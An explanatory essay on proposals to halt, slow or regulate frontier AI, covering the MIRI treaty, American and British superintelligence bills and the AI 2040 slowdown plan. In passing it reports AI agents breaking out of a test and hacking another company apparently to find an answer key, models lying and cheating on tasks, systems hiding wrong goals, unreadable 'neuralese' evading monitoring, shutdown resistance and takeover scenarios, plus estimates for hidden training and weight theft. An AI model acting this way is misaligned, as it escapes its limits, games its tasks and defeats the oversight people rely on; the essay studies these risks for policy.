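# Can a pause or regulation of AI prevent human extinction and keep humans relevant?

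## Two aims: survival and continued human influence

Under proposals to pause or regulate artificial intelligence (AI), governments or AI companies would stop or slow work on more capable systems, or attach conditions to it. Supporters of these proposals have two aims. The first is survival, which means preventing a catastrophe that kills humanity or permanently subordinates it. The second is human relevance, which means that people continue to shape the economy, the state and culture because these need their work, consent or judgement.

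Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and some of the people who run them now want to slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

### Why one aim can succeed without the other

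People could survive and still lose their influence. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises an argument by Jan Kulveit and co-authors that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human workers, customers and voters. Once AI does the work, that dependence weakens. The AI systems in this scenario follow instructions and deceive no one, but competition pushes firms and officials to hand over more and more decisions. Some versions might even be pleasant to live in. The profile mentions a society that benevolent AI systems run expertly while humans flourish, which would meet the aim of survival but not that of relevance.

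Even a plan written to prevent extinction can give up a good deal of human influence. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo tells Luisa Rodriguez that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 and that a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. Around 2040, according to the commentary *Introducing Plan A*, governments hand AI systems the "sovereignty layer" of the state. Human leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues have reasons for each step. People keep a political voice throughout, but their labour hardly matters any more.

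A policy can also protect human influence without protecting survival. A government could reserve certain jobs for people, tax AI revenue and require a human signature on every official decision. None of those rules would cover a developer's own test environment, where the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 began. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked a separate company, apparently looking for the answer key. The attack hurt nobody and cost little. Amodei worries about a later swarm of more capable agents with the same disposition.

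The two aims are connected because extinction would immediately end human influence. Losing influence would also threaten survival, but slowly and much less certainly. 80,000 Hours treats extinction as the extreme case of disempowerment, and is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are. Some campaigners pursue both aims together. Irreplaceable, a new American advocacy group, wants every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in *Our Plan*.

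### Four routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. It can start with an ordinary training error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The problem of alignment is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable system with the wrong goal might hide that its goal is wrong.

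Misuse means that people use AI to do harm. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Kokotajlo considers most misuse manageable, except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

Power can become concentrated even if AI is obedient. *AI 2040* argues that if one company aligned superintelligence, a tiny group or even one person would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Better alignment makes that army more useful to its owner. A rival state that foresaw this might also go to war before the balance of power shifted.

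In slow displacement, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without any takeover as institutions come to rely on AI instead of them. For example, a company board might overrule its AI's advice, watch the share price fall, and not try again. This kind of loss makes the two aims harder to separate. People who end up idle but safe and comfortable have lost only their relevance, but survival is also in question if the loss is permanent and institutions stop meeting human needs.

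In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) single out AI takeover as the irreversible one of these routes. They think humanity could probably survive misuse, war or mass unemployment, terrible as they might be. In a takeover, AI systems might kill people to stop them from building competing AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

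Nobody can measure the odds of extinction, so estimates are judgements. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming AI that outperforms humans at every task. They also cite Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Supporters of a halt argue from the same numbers that no other industry could operate with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

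### How companies build and improve a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Each is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, processing enormous quantities of text and images and adjusting the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise others, for instance by checking whether mathematics or code is correct. They then connect the trained model to other software and either release it or use it inside the company.

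A model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody can read its goals from them with any confidence or correct a bad goal by hand. This is a large part of the safety problem. It also means that policy has to work mostly on what goes into a model, where there are several places to intervene.

Chips are the most tangible input to AI. They supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, and the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A handful of companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design the chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most treaty proposals therefore start with counting chips and monitoring the data centres that house them.

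A government could instead regulate the training run, the process that turns chips and data into a new model. The computing for a single frontier run costs roughly $500 million, so a run is hard to do by accident. The usual legal tool is a FLOP threshold, a limit set by the number of arithmetic operations in training. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. A training limit doesn't fully cap what a finished model can do, because "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, perform better with more compute at the time of use.

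Algorithms are harder to police. Better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, on an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in somewhere between two and a half and six and a half years. A fixed threshold would therefore permit more and more capable models as time passed. For this reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on algorithms as well as the chips. (Training data is a further input, and has grown about two and a half times a year.)

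AI-assisted research is another input to AI progress. In recursive self-improvement, AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, which may speed up progress. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. A rule aimed at this input would limit how much of their AI research companies automate, or how fast they automate it, and could do so without restricting chips or customers.

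As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the major AI companies, which is probably the most relevant fact about their abilities. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier they could barely produce one coherent line. They have made breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics, and they speed up scientific research. They can also find and exploit weaknesses in real software, which helps both defenders and attackers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. In a comment on it, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote that the leading developers were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

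### Halt, slowdown and regulation

A pause is any deliberate stop to frontier AI development, temporary or open-ended. A halt is an open-ended pause in which developers build nothing more capable until they meet stated safety conditions. A slowdown deliberately limits the speed of development without stopping it. Regulation means binding rules on developers that allow development to continue, perhaps as fast as before.

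*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a March 2026 essay, argues for restraint on the grounds that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity. Using AI to do the safety research shortens the time required but does not eliminate it.

The best-known early attempt to buy that time was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March with 31,810 signatures. Its signers wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Development continued. Six months later, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that companies were "rushing to build more and more powerful systems".

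Current proposals range from a worldwide halt to rules that would not slow AI development. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, drafted the strictest, a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops large training runs and dangerous research, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, is almost as strict. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. This prohibition is narrower than the treaty because it would not have to stop every improvement short of superintelligence.

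*AI 2040* proposes a slowdown by treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Under the plan, developers pause in the mid-2030s, once AI roughly matches the best human experts, and go no further if alignment remains unsolved. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting a slowdown with American regulation and then trying to extend it abroad.

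The companies' own proposals are looser. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from employees, asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI, but not to use them yet. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By November, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slowdown. These positions are barely compatible, because wanting the option of a pause is different from wanting a pause. His outline for legislation combines ordinary regulation, such as risk assessments and audits, with speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

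Regulation that sets no limit on the pace of AI development is among the loosest options. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended registering large stocks of compute, auditing powerful systems, and licensing developers only if they prove their systems safe. If regulators never granted a licence, this would amount to a halt, so how loose it is depends on how strictly officials apply it.

Policies that directly protect human influence, such as a tax on AI revenue or a requirement for human oversight of decisions, do not fit on this scale because they are compatible with both a halt to AI development and no restraint on it at all. The table shows what supporters of each kind of policy intend it to do.

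| Kind of policy | For survival | For human influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | Prevent superintelligence until developers know how to align it | Keep AI from taking over much more human work in the meantime |
| Slowdown | Give alignment research and oversight time to keep up | Give workers, voters and governments time to adapt, and keep any one group from gaining a monopoly |
| Regulation | Make developers test for dangers, report them and reduce them while they keep building | Give the public, through law, a say in how companies build and use AI |
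| Direct protection of human influence | Stop a gradual loss of influence before it becomes irreversible | Keep people's decisions, votes and incomes secure as AI does more of the work |

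## Proposals to stop: a treaty halt and national bans on superintelligence

People who want to stop AI development, rather than regulate it, think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so nobody can write a rule that would do it. Their most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the treaty is an attempt to work out what governments would have to do if the book is right. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have since proposed national bans, which are shorter than the treaty and define what is prohibited differently.

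### The case for stopping

Developers train a model until it behaves well in the situations they test, and then rely on it to behave well in others. Scher and colleagues point out that this approach already fails on problems far easier than superintelligence. Users can get models to produce material that developers tried to block. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, and developers have not managed to train this out of them. Supporters of a halt doubt that companies unable to fix these faults in today's systems will do better with a system smarter than they are.

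In other industries, such as aviation, investigators find the cause of an accident and later designs are safer. If a superintelligence took over, people would not get a second attempt. Supporters of a halt also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems capable enough to take over, in which case success with weaker systems would prove little.

Supporters of a halt do not think licences and safety tests are enough. An aviation regulator can check a design against engineering standards that work, but no such standards exist for alignment, and regulators know no more about it than the companies do. Supporters therefore argue that a developer could pass every required test and still release a system that kills everyone.

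Waiting for clearer signs of danger is also risky, because researchers cannot predict how much training will give a model a dangerous ability. Containing a dangerous model that already exists is much harder than stopping a training run, because a government has to control everyone who can run a copy, not just a few large data centres.

Some companies hope AI will soon do alignment research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that any AI capable enough to solve alignment may be too dangerous to trust with the work. They concede that the plan might work if companies became far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

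The argument's strongest point is that failure would be irreversible, so even a modest chance of it would justify a halt. The size of that chance is much less clear. Today's models sometimes lie and exploit loopholes, which shows that training does not produce reliable obedience, but not that a more capable model would try to take over or would succeed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim that alignment is off track. A reader who puts the risk at one in a thousand, or expects it to fall as companies learn from each generation of models, has little reason to accept a halt that could last decades.

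### How the draft treaty would work

The United States and China would lead the coalition through a two-member Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

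These two countries are in charge because a halt without either would soon fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have trouble signing a treaty alongside China. It could instead declare itself bound by the rules, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

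The central rule bars anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations in a single run. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must use only training methods from an approved list, submit its code, open its data to the technical body and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions, for example for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

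The treaty sets a separate cap of 10²³ operations on further training of models that already exist when it takes effect. Anyone can download many of these models, and no government could recall the copies, so the treaty tries only to stop people from improving them substantially.

The largest training runs have probably used more than a hundred times as much computing as the cap allows. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because they want a wide margin, since nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A cap below what countries already have is unusual, but it has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

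Governments can enforce a cap on computing only if they know where the chips are. The treaty would give each country 120 days to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in a declared facility and register its chips by location, type and, where possible, serial number. The country would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing AI services under supervision.

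### How long would a hidden cluster need?

The limit of 16 chips is based partly on how much computing a cheater could do. Suppose a group keeps 16 H100s off the register and trains a model in secret. In the low-precision arithmetic that developers often use for training, each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume a chip runs at half its maximum speed in practice, so the group could perform 16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations a second.

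At that rate, 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The cap on new models is a hundred times higher, so the group would need two years to reach it. The table also shows the time needed to reach the cap on further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues do not calculate this time, but it follows from the same assumptions.

| Limit in the treaty | Operations | Time on 16 hidden H100s |
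| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer needs approval above this level | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Nobody may train an existing model further than this | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Nobody may train a new model above this level | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

The result is reassuring for new models, because after two years of training on chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025, the group's model would have used less computing power than DeepSeek-V3 did.

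A group that starts from a powerful downloaded model is a bigger worry, because it does not have to repeat the original training and could reach the legal limit for modifying the model in about ten weeks. The largest models might need more memory than 16 chips have, which would slow the group down. Even so, the chip limit protects the rule on modifying models much less well than it protects the other rule.

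Cheats could also pool their chips. Ten hidden clusters working together would reach the cap on new models in 73 days if slow connections didn't delay them. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so this would break the treaty, but each site would still be small and hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably locate data centres of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

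All of these times assume that training methods don't improve. If the methods improve threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, then after two years the hidden cluster could do in 81 days what now takes it two years.

### Restricting research

The treaty's research restrictions are meant to prevent that progress. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would class each line of work as "controlled", meaning researchers may do it under monitoring, or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

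A single discovery could make the compute limits ineffective with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years. Scher and colleagues also worry that methods unlike current ones might need far fewer chips.

They think the ban is feasible because few people can do this work. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work, and some organisations would have American and Chinese auditors on site.

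The ban on research is probably the hardest part of the treaty to defend in a free society. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Whether that rule violates freedom of speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could decide it. It would also be hard to define which research is banned, since a better way to train a model of proteins may also be a better way to train a general one. Scher and colleagues say that research bans are normally a bad idea and that they would prefer not to need one. They accept that a government could abuse the treaty's surveillance powers, but the alternative seems worse to them, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

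The treaty has another gap, which has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote it. It lets people run existing models fairly freely, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. If running a model can now advance AI research, as Amodei's account of recursive self-improvement implies, a cap on training is no longer enough to stop progress. Scher and colleagues foresaw this case and said governments would also have to control how people run models, which they expected to be more invasive.

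### Enforcement

A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions, or require the country to give up AI hardware.

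Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, and a country that takes one must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. Protective Actions can also target countries outside the treaty, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The treaty encourages countries to join by letting members buy AI chips, which non-members generally cannot do.

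A challenge inspection requires consensus in the council, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and letting any member take a Protective Action without asking the council first. For hidden sites in the two leading countries, enforcement therefore depends on the threat of sabotage or force between nuclear powers. The treaty would at least make that threat more predictable, because both sides would have agreed in advance what could provoke it.

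### Joining in stages and ending the halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign this treaty, so they sketch a gradual route to it. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries would start tracking chips and researching verification. Later they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. Binding commitments and limits would follow.

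The gradual route fits poorly with the rest of the plan because, if the case for stopping is right, more chips spread around the world and companies get closer to a model that is dangerous to run with each year of delay. Scher and colleagues offer the stages as one possible path and do not recommend it over others.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the halt once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty's main purpose is thus survival, and protecting human influence is optional.

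One objection is that the treaty has no real exit plan. Its text provides for unlimited duration and a review conference every three years, but sets no test for ending the halt. Conditions for ending the halt appear in the accompanying paper, where Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate. The whole council must agree to any amendment, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, whatever its reasons.

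The conditions may also be impossible to meet during a halt. If the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, researchers cannot build a record of solving them while training such systems is banned. The treaty does allow exceptions for safety research, and the proposed global project could test methods on somewhat more capable models under close supervision. But that project would be a controlled end to the halt, and Scher and colleagues do not explain how it would decide that the next model was safe enough to train.

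They think a fixed end date would be no better, because it might arrive before the problem is solved. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than a short one that leaders would have to extend. This is a fair reply to the demand for a date, but it does not address the demand for a test of when the halt can end. Without such a test, every member has reason to wonder whether the others will ever agree to end it.

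A country that leaves early must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains a possible target of Protective Actions afterwards. The United States or China would probably not accept these terms once it had decided to leave. Scher and colleagues themselves mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

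PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has a simpler proposal. It calls for a treaty, an international AI safety agency, and a pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The last requirement makes human influence a condition for ending the pause, though democratic control is at least as hard to measure as safety.

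### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill for a national ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had opened and written rules for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

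The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of experts. It would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, for instance if a model resisted shutdown commands. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning that the government would dissolve it.

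The ban is permanent, but the pause on other advanced AI ends when the agency's rules are ready, even if nobody has shown that alignment is solved. The length of the pause would depend heavily on who was president, because a supporter could let the agency take its time and an opponent could have weak rules written within months.

MIRI estimates that an American pause alone would gain only about six months, given competition from China. Sanders and Casar try to address this with a bill that would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad. The bill and the treaty are fairly compatible, because every member of the treaty would need a domestic agency and criminal penalties roughly like those in the bill.

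The bill has some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, since Republicans control both chambers and had struggled to agree even on milder AI rules, while President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. A few days earlier, the Senate had blocked an AI "kill switch" bill from a Republican, John Kennedy, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the defeat is weaker evidence of the Senate's views than one might assume from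 the headline. The Sanders–Casar bill appears not to have advanced since September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill for a similar ban in the UK on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that the campaign group ControlAI drew it up. The draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or run a superintelligence. A developer would be guilty if it set out to build one or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so.

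The draft also covers steps on the way to superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills" in their models: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Compute suppliers designated by the government would have to keep records of their customers. If a model's skills came close to a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rules.

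Automated AI research would be a crime in itself. It means having AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI without a person approving their goals and methods before each main stage. An individual could go to prison for life for this offence or for building a superintelligence, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so this part of the ban could matter immediately. A company could stay within the law if a person approved each stage. The approvals might slow research considerably, or hardly at all if they became a formality. The company could also move the work abroad, because the ban applies only if a substantial part of it happens in the UK. The draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide treaty and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject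 at least twice a year.

On 11 September, more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the signers came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

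Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. Bills like Sobel's are low in the order on such Fridays and often get no debating time. There appear to be no news reports of a debate or vote on it that day. Pinsent Masons had noted that private members' bills very rarely become law, and the government opposes this one.

Sobel expected the bill to "compel the government to reckon with the threats", a more modest aim than passing it. By that measure, the bill may have had some effect. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, another MP, from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to use a debate in October to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement. More than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's looser call for binding regulation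 of the most powerful AI, while about 70 signed the letter, which suggests that regulation is easier to support than a ban.

### Compute or capability?

Any ban on superintelligence has to define something that nobody has built. The MIRI treaty defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but makes little use of this definition. Instead, it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors then only need to know how many operations a training run will use, which they can estimate before it begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settled on limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

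Compute is a poor measure of danger, however. A harmless scientific model might exceed the cap and need an exemption, while a new method might produce a dangerous model well below it. Defining banned models by capability avoids both problems, even as training methods improve. But a regulator can test a model only once it exists, and if the model is a superintelligence, the ban has already failed. Developers would also have to guess whether their next training run was a crime.

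The American bill may define superintelligence so broadly that it covers AI already on sale. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They do not specify which humans they mean, or how many kinds of task. Today's frontier models arguably meet the standard if it is an ordinary adult doing office work, but they do not if it is the best expert in nearly every field. Cappelletti described the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability, a higher bar than the sponsors' "match or exceed". Researchers usually call AI that only matches people artificial general intelligence and treat it as a step before superintelligence.

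The rest of the bill suggests that the sponsors meant something narrower. It treats advanced AI as a separate category, which companies could develop again once the new department had written its rules. That category would be almost empty if the best current models already counted as superintelligence. Sanders also spoke to the Associated Press about the moment "when it becomes smarter than human beings" as still to come. Neither sponsor appears to have answered the objection directly. A company could face dissolution, and its staff 20 years in prison, depending on how a court interprets "human" and "broad".

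If Congress adopted a stricter definition and banned only AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything, the ban would spare every current product. But it would also permit a system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else, and such a system might quickly produce the banned kind. Safety would then depend on the department's rules for advanced AI, which nobody has written.

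The British proposals define superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal, covered AI that could "escape human oversight" and endanger national security by itself. ControlAI's draft of the Sobel bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Current models probably fall well short of this, so the definition avoids the problem with the American one.

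To stop developers before they reach superintelligence, the draft would bar them from materially improving a model's precursor skills, whatever their present level. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 presumably have the first of those skills already. They would remain legal, but OpenAI could not make them materially better at hacking. Almost any improvement in programming makes a model better at hacking, though. British regulators would therefore stop most frontier development in the country if they applied the rule strictly, and very little if they applied it leniently.

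## A slowdown by treaty: the AI 2040 plan

Scher and colleagues would stop frontier training first and work out later how to resume it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let development continue under a treaty between the United States and China, slowly enough that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the treaty, companies in the scenario would have built it in 2030. The plan is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on how it would work. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios. AI Futures Project wrote the new scenario as a recommendation, but does not expect governments to follow it.

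In the story, the American president who takes office in 2029 has five options. Under Plan D, for "default", companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States uses its lead over China to gain a few months for safety work. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to extend the lead. Plan S shuts AI development down, and Plan A is a deal to slow it. AI 2040 also includes short versions of the three racing plans, in which talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance.

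### Buying time

The plan's first principle is a ban on rapid recursive self-improvement. Companies would keep improving AI at roughly the pace of the past two decades. The two governments would cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains why a slowdown of a few months would probably not be enough. A capable model with the wrong goals might hide them, so developers can't just test, fix and move on. They will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design.

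Safer methods may also be slower. Today's reasoning models work through problems in a written chain of thought, which people can read for signs of plotting. Some researchers expect a more efficient design, called "neuralese", in which a model passes along its intermediate thoughts as numbers that people can't read. If neuralese were five times as efficient, a company in a race could hardly refuse it. Kokotajlo also mentions that some of the coding tasks companies train on have no legitimate solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies remove these tasks when they find them, but perfect data is not their highest priority while they are racing.

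A slowdown can also be too slow. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that the biggest danger of delay is that the deal collapses. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, until 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors can't find everyone who might train one.

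The AI 2040 plan proposes a slowdown of about ten years. Kokotajlo calls this a round number that is fairly close to what the modelling behind the plan suggests. He would lengthen the slowdown if alignment research went badly, and might shorten it if AI systems looked well aligned and an incoming government planned to abandon the deal.

### Total research transparency

Frontier companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they build AI, including their code, methods and experiments, as the work happens. The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres would only run finished models for customers, and most of what customers do there would stay private. Research data centres would train new models, and American and Chinese auditors would monitor everything in them.

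Each research site would sort its information into three databases. The first would hold the models' weights and some of the training data, and no human would be allowed to look inside. The second would hold the rest, such as code and the AI systems' chains of thought, and researchers at the site could read it. The third would be public and record everything that enters or leaves. Anyone could request an item from the second database, and that item would then become public. Anyone could also buy computing time at the site and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

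The weights stay secret because a terrorist who had them could remove a model's safeguards, and a hidden project could start from a finished system. To make theft harder, each site could send out only about one megabyte a second. Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but that seems to assume enormous models. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take 23 days to send. For the theft to take two decades, the model would have to be more than 300 times as large. The thief would also have to outbid everyone else for the connection and disguise the weights, since all outgoing data is public. In the plan, the cap is one layer of defence among several.

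AI 2040 recommends publishing so much mainly because it would help governments make better decisions. Officials will have to judge whether a new design is safe, and the only experts with the latest information now work for the companies. Publication would let academics, nonprofits and competitors look for mistakes. It would also weaken the incentive to race. If a company developed neuralese, its models would become harder to monitor, and its competitors could immediately copy any advantage it gained.

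The drawback is that hidden projects would learn the same methods. The supplement compares full publication with two more secretive arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, while the public gets edited reports | About 47% |
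| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send anything out | About 14% |

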